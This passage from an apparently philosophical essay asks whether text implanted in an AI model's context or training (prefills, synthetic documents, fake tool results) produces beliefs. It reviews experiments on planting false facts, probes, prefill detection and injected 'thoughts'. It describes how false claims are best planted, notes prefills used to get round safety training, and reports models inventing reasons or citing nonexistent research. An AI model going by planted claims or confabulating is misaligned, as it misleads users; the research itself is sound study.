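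- **Training on synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Prompting is the closest to implanted text because it leaves the weights alone.

To test whether an implanted claim affected more than a model's answers to direct questions, the researchers set tasks that the claim should affect but that didn't mention it. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for an oven, discuss safety in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped unclear answers. Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, except with some of the most absurd claims, while weight editing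 mostly failed.

One of the claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. A user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, without mentioning the claim. The prompted and document-trained models both recommended the courses and cited nonexistent research. The edited model suggested a balance and didn't mention Fibonacci.

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the models they had just been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in a passage that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept all but the most absurd claims, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

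For example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022, but in the implanted story it passed by 52 per cent to 48. The prompted model first said that it had passed. When the user attributed this answer to a different model with false beliefs, the prompted model replied that 59 per cent had voted against it. The document-trained model still said that the amendment had passed when given the same challenge.

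Longer reasoning had little effect on claims implanted by document training. When given up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

The researchers also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or document training, it usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, along with 20 facts that were not implanted. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested them on the one left out. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Those they missed were among the most plausible of the falsehoods implanted by documents, including every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier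 events.

The model may believe implanted claims even if a probe can single them out. The invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues think their probes may have relied on this difference.

### What the challenges show about the 9:40

A model that gives up a claim under pressure may still have believed it. A woman who learns that somebody has been forging entries in her diary ought to doubt what she read there. A model that defended 9:40 against every objection would be a poor example of a believer.

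In the Kansas case, the model went back to the real result, which was already stored in its weights. This counts against calling the implanted claim a belief, because the prompt seems to have hidden the model's earlier belief without replacing it. The implanted train time is different because a model has no stored knowledge of which trains run this morning, so a challenge could lead it back only to answering that the time is unknown. The robustness tests mostly used prompts that contradicted knowledge in the weights, and a claim that contradicts nothing stored there might hold up better.

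Document-trained claims also did better when they were more plausible. The probability the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. A claim about a 9:40 train to Leeds is very ordinary, so it would probably benefit from this effect.

Other experiments in the same study come closer to implanted text. In one, the researchers kept the background story in the system prompt and added 20 exchanges to the context, each with a reply in the assistant's name. Eight replies supported the false claim, and the other twelve answered unrelated questions correctly. This combination worked better than the story alone but less well than the best persuasive prompt. The replies seem to have helped, but eight similar statements from a user might have had the same effect, so the experiment can't show that putting them in the assistant's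 name mattered.

In another experiment, the researchers started the model's reply with a call to a search tool, then supplied an invented result that told the false story. This resembles the timetable entry changed from 9:14 to 9:40 in a tool's output, and it was the most effective way to put a claim into the context. A system prompt was the least effective. Statements from users fell in between and had more effect when they seemed more authoritative. A true search result also led document-trained models to drop many of the false claims they had held on to in argument. So the models responded to evidence, as believers should, but the appearance of good evidence was enough to persuade them.

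Slocum and colleagues also asked models to criticise an answer they had just given. Models were somewhat better at finding the falsehood when the user attributed the answer to another model than when the user said "You generated the above". If this carries over to implanted text, the assistant label may make the model slightly less likely to question a false claim.

### Playing along

A model might plan the morning around the 9:40 departure without believing anything. It could be playing an assistant who has checked the timetable, and write "9:25" because that is what the character would say next.

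Slocum and colleagues told models to pretend that a false claim was true. The models answered direct questions much like believers would. But they kept up the pretense badly when also told to examine their own reasoning, and they gave far fewer false answers when a false answer could hurt someone. In those cases, document-trained models stayed closer to the implanted claim, at least for the technical claims and the false news stories.

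When training documents began with a notice that they were false, the model still absorbed all but the most absurd claims. But a model trained on invented chats that told it to pretend stopped giving the false answers once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, pretending and believing are different states in a model, even when they produce the same replies.

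This suggests an experiment on implanted text. The user says she is taking her father to hospital for an operation and that any later train would be too late. A model that is playing along should now stop relying on the 9:40. But a cautious model that believes in the train might do that too, and suggest checking the time again, so the experiment needs two comparison transcripts, one in which the user pastes in a timetable that shows a 9:40 and one in which she tells the model to pretend there is one.

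Suppose that in both comparison transcripts the model relies on the 9:40 in 95 of 100 runs on an ordinary day. When the operation is at stake, that number falls to 85 with the pasted timetable and 30 with the pretence. If reliance on the implanted sentence falls to about 80, the model is treating it as information, and if it falls to about 35, the model is probably playing along.

Any such verdict would also apply if the model had written "9:40" itself at the same point, because the same tokens would leave the model in the same state.

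The objection that a model merely continues a text is too vague to test. Everything a model writes continues a text, whether or not the model has beliefs, just as everything a person says involves moving muscles. A more precise version is that the model tracks what the assistant in the text would say but has no state that tracks the train itself.

The two possibilities would lead to different behavior when the transcript shows that the assistant is wrong. Suppose the user pastes in a timetable that lists only a 9:14 train, and the developer then inserts a reply that gives the time as 9:40. A model that tracks the assistant's claims might keep using 9:40, while one that tracks the train should correct the mistake. A correction isn't conclusive evidence that the model tracks the train, because a good assistant in a text would also correct the mistake.

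A better test would be to look inside the model for two patterns, one that marks a statement as true and another that marks it as something the assistant has said. A researcher could then change each pattern separately. If the advice about when to leave changed only when the second pattern was changed, the model would be following a script. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, can look like truth on a limited set of sentences, so the test sentences would have to include many plainly false statements that the assistant had made.

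One finding hints that the distinction between belief and supposition may not always be sharp. When Slocum and colleagues examined which features their harder probe relied on, some of them responded to hypothetical scenarios. Even claims that a model had learned from thousands of documents may therefore have had something in common with suppositions.

### Beliefs that last for one conversation

Implanted text causes a state that lasts only while the transcript is in use. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation, but they leave open how stable a belief has to be.

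People often have short-lived beliefs. A traveller sees on a board that her train leaves from platform 6, walks there and has forgotten the number an hour later. She still believed, while she was walking, that her train left from platform 6. Somebody with severe amnesia may lose new beliefs within minutes, but that doesn't mean he never had them.

A pause in the conversation is also a weak objection. If the user goes to lunch, the model computes nothing about her train until she returns. A sleeping traveller isn't thinking about her train either, but she still believes it is the 9:40 because of how she would answer and act if someone woke her. If the transcript is saved, the model's answers will also reflect the 9:40 when the user returns.

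The comparison also fails because the traveller can use her belief about platform 6 in anything she does during those minutes, from texting a friend to directing a stranger, whereas the implanted 9:40 affects only one conversation. The model's weights may be serving thousands of others at the same time, and if a user in one of those asks about trains to Leeds, the implanted text doesn't affect the answer. If the believer is the model as a whole, it seems both to have the belief and to lack it. It makes more sense to say that the believer is the model as it runs on a particular transcript, in which case the belief lasts as long as the believer does. By contrast, a claim implanted by training on documents is in the weights, so it can affect every conversation.

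Within a conversation, a belief should still change in a sensible way. The standard rule, which Herrmann and Levinstein give as an example, is that if E is the strongest thing a thinker learns between two times, her new probability for any claim A should be her old probability for A given E:

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

For implanted text, E is only the fact that certain words have appeared in an assistant turn. Suppose that, before they appeared, the model gave a 9:40 departure a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If those words are 20 times as likely to appear when there is a 9:40 as when there isn't, the odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to about 0.69. The user then reports that the station board shows only a 9:14. If that report is 50 times as likely when there is no 9:40, the odds fall to 20 to 450, and the probability to about 0.04.

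Nobody would expect a model or a person to follow these figures exactly. But if the model kept advising the user to catch the 9:40 after hearing about the board, or lost track of the 9:40 as soon as she mentioned lunch, it would be harder to call the state a belief. Neither failure would settle the matter, because philosophers agree much less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one moment.

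## Whether a model can tell that words were implanted

A model might plan a user's morning around a time, 9:40, given in an implanted sentence, and still say the sentence wasn't its own if she asked about it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied how Claude models decide which words are their own by inserting unrelated words into their replies and asking the models whether they had meant them.

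### The forced word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave a model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically apologised and called it an accident.

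The model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. It could instead use its earlier prediction of the reply, because its activations just before the reply already favour some words over others. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's intention. He notes that a model might also use something in between, such as a half-processed version of the sentence.

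To test whether earlier activations mattered, he added a vector for "bread" to them while the model processed the sentence about the painting, before the forced word. He had made the vector from the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread. The transcript stayed the same, but the model now accepted "bread" as the word it had meant to say.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. He compared three conditions: no injection, injection of the concept that matched the forced word, and injection of some other concept. The third condition is a useful control because any injection might disturb the model enough to change its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether Opus 4.1 said in each answer that it had intended the word. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 less likely to deny intending the word.

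In another control, he injected the matching concept after the forced word, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say that word. This had no similar effect, so "bread" had to be active in the model before the word appeared, not just when the model answered.

The injection might still have worked by making the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case "bread" would be a sensible reply whatever the model had intended. Lindsey partly addressed this by checking that the model could still copy the sentence accurately. But a model may use different information to copy a sentence than to judge what it is about. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier internal states, but weaker evidence that those states are intentions.

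The effect in Opus 4.1 was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Injecting it about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in his other tests of what models can report about their internal states, was not effective. He concludes that models use several separate mechanisms for these tasks. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect of the Claude models he tested, though many others showed it to some degree.

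When Opus 4.1 accepted a forced word, it sometimes invented a reason for saying it. In one example from Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the model said it had written "bread" because it was thinking of a short story in which the word followed a line about a crooked painting. It then backed away from this explanation. Lindsey didn't count the answer as an apology, since the model had first claimed the word as its own. In another example, the model invented a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

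### How surprising is 9:40?

A word's surprise measures how improbable the model found it:

surprise in bits = −log₂ P(word | all the tokens before it)

Suppose a reply has reached "The train to Leeds leaves at", and the user has mentioned a 9:40 train. If the model gives "9:40" a probability of 0.60, its surprisal is 0.74 bits. In another conversation, where the model gives it a probability of 0.02, its surprisal is 5.64 bits.

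Software sampling from the model's probabilities will pick a word with a probability of 0.02 about once in 50 attempts. The same tokens produce the same state in the model, whether the software picked that word or a developer typed it. A low probability can be evidence that somebody else supplied the word, but it doesn't record where the word came from.

How strong the evidence is depends on what the other writer would have chosen. Let P be the model's probability for the word and Q the probability that a developer who implants a word would choose that one. Then:

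odds of implanting after seeing the word = odds before × Q / P

Imagine that developers implant the time in one conversation out of ten, so the odds start at 1 to 9. They choose among 50 times at random, so Q is 0.02. Three possible values of P give very different results:

| Model's probability for "9:40" | Surprise | Odds that a developer supplied it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.74 bits | 1 to 270 | 0.4% |
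| 0.02 | 5.64 bits | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 13.29 bits | 200 to 9 | 96% |

In the middle row, the word is fairly surprising but provides no evidence either way, because the developer and the model were equally likely to choose it.

A model should also expect some surprise from its own words. Suppose it gives one time a probability of 0.60 and each of twenty others a probability of 0.02. The average surprise of the times it samples, called the entropy, is:

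0.60 × 0.74 + 20 × 0.02 × 5.64 = 2.70 bits

If many such replies averaged 5.64 bits, somebody would probably have been choosing the unlikely times. But in any one reply, the model could still have produced an unlikely time itself.

An observer who knows the software's settings can sometimes tell that somebody supplied a word. If the software always takes the most probable word, it will never pick the one with a probability of 0.02, so that word must have been implanted. But the setting isn't part of the transcript, and it doesn't change the state that the word causes in the model.

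Lindsey's question was also about whether the model intended to say the word, which isn't the same as where the word came from. If the software had sampled "bread" by chance, "It was an accident" would have been a reasonable answer, much as it would be for a person after a slip of the tongue. After he injected the concept of bread, "I meant to say it" may have described the model's altered state fairly well, even though he had supplied the word.

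### Checking the words against a plan

A surprising word affects what a model does next, even when nobody asks the model about the word. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how surprising the latest token is. When they pushed the activations towards high surprise, the model became less certain about the next token. They also had five models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and each model was most certain about the next token when reading its own replies.

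This sense of surprise doesn't explain how the model reports a prefill. In one test, the user asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting. The researchers also told Llama to say afterwards whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill, then started the reply with "Haggis is". Llama usually said that the beginning was a prefill.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate results that the system had stored for the user's request with results from a request to describe haggis, and left the reply unchanged. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 on five topics where short prefills reliably led to detection. Afterward, the probability fell below 0.01 on four of these topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements.

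The reverse swap made the model report that its own words were a prefill. The model freely chose a food and wrote about it, and the researchers then replaced the stored results for the request with those from the request about haggis. They could produce this error in all eight subjects they tried, although it sometimes depended on when they made the swap.

Both swaps could work even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The researchers also split the swap's effect into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding the rest reproduced the whole effect.

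G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the content of its reply with a plan it stored when it read the request, and that it does so only when it needs to report on a prefill. This check is more specific than noticing an improbable word. But the plan is the same whether the model or a developer writes what follows, so the comparison can't directly show who wrote the reply. It can show only that the reply departs from the plan, and the model's own sampled words may sometimes depart from it too.

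A similar mechanism could fail to detect the implanted sentence about the train. The sentence fits what the model was likely to produce if the user has just asked for confirmation of a 9:40 train, but not if it appears in the middle of a French lesson. The model might therefore label the sentence as implanted in the lesson and as its own after the user's question, even though a developer wrote it both times.

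### Injected thoughts

Activation injection puts no odd word in the text for a model to detect, at least until the model starts to answer. Lindsey tested whether Claude could detect the injection itself. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could notice that it was talking about bread and infer that somebody had injected the idea. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect anything. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent,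 which is still well below the success rate.

To test whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports another argument for taking the result seriously, which is that a vector for a concept such as bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. So the vector can't produce the answer "yes" simply by making the model talk about bread.

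Researchers have since found similar behaviour in models that anyone can download, along with reasons to interpret it cautiously. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested large Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Qwen said "apple" in 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where it named a wrong concept.

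Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, with continued injection sometimes pushing them towards the right word. They found no relation between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concept. If the models could read the concept directly, one would expect their mistakes to be close to it, such as guessing "music" when injected with "trumpets".

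One of their experiments also used implanted text. Before asking about injected thoughts, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with a concept word, such as "Bread". When they injected nothing, neither model ever reported an injected thought, even though the transcript attributed the odd reply to it. The models may well have noticed that "Bread" was out of place, but they didn't treat it as a sign of injection. When they did inject the concept, the visible word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

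Lederman and Mahowald had earlier argued that some of the reports came from direct access, meaning that the model used the internal state itself instead of inferring the answer from other evidence. With injection at some layers, Qwen was much more likely to report an injection in itself than in another model described in a transcript. They later lost confidence in this argument because the question about the other model had a much longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its reports also became rare. With a short prompt about another model, a gap between the two kinds of report often remained, but they now think the results depend too much on wording to support a firm conclusion.

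Some of Qwen's other answers are also hard to explain as self-knowledge. At one setting where its reports of injection seemed most credible, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. Under the same conditions, it said in 16.3 per cent of usable answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

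Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models detect injection in particular or just anything unusual. In some trials they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no interference, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought. With manipulation of the text as a third choice, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no interference.

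This undermines the claim that these two models can tell an altered state from altered text, but it doesn't establish that they have no access to their own states. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system could monitor what its states represent without registering where they came from. It could also detect a sign of injection without representing the state at all, for example by reacting whenever some number inside the model gets too large.

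### What disowning says about belief

Functionalists can count disowning a statement as part of a state's role. People who believe they checked a timetable will normally say so when asked, and may defend what they read there. If a model calls "I checked the timetable" an accident and doesn't defend it, its state lacks part of that belief's role.

A woman who discovers that somebody forged an entry in her diary may still believe the entry's claim that the train leaves at 9:40, perhaps because the forger had no reason to lie about it. A model might likewise disown the implanted sentence about the train and go on telling the user to leave at 9:25. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and found that recognising an implanted turn and declining to follow it don't always occur together.

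It also matters whether anyone asks the model if it wrote the words. If the model checks a reply against its plan only when asked about a prefill, an implanted claim may guide its answers until then. A functionalist can still call that claim a belief, just as people often believe a statistic and repeat it confidently until a friend asks where they read it.

Functionalists still have no reason to treat implanted words as a special case, because the model would also classify an equally improbable word that the software had sampled as not its own.

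Historical theorists can reply that an origin matters whether or not the thinker can detect it. In Davidson's comparison with sunburn, the cause matters even if nothing in the skin reveals it. Similarly, a model that accepts an implanted "I checked the timetable" still hasn't checked it. When the swapped results led Llama to call its own answer a prefill, Llama had still written it.

Teleosemanticists can also use the experiments as evidence of what training selected for, because they need to know whether fine-tuning gave assistant turns the function of recording the model's own work. Lindsey's original 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that checking words against earlier predictions could help a fine-tuned model notice prefills, which people often use to get round its safety training. If fine-tuning favoured the check for this reason, that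 would strengthen the case for such a function. But keeping track of unlikely words also helps a model predict ordinary text, so the check might be a by-product of pretraining.

Even if fine-tuning favoured the check because it caught prefills, teleosemanticists would disagree about what its alarm means. Suppose the software samples an improbable word, and the check raises an alarm and the model disowns the word. Millikan could say the alarm means that somebody else supplied the word, because that is what made past alarms useful, so this alarm is false. Neander would say it means only that the word doesn't match the earlier prediction, because that is all the mechanism can respond to, so the alarm is true, just as the frog's signal is true of a speck of dirt.
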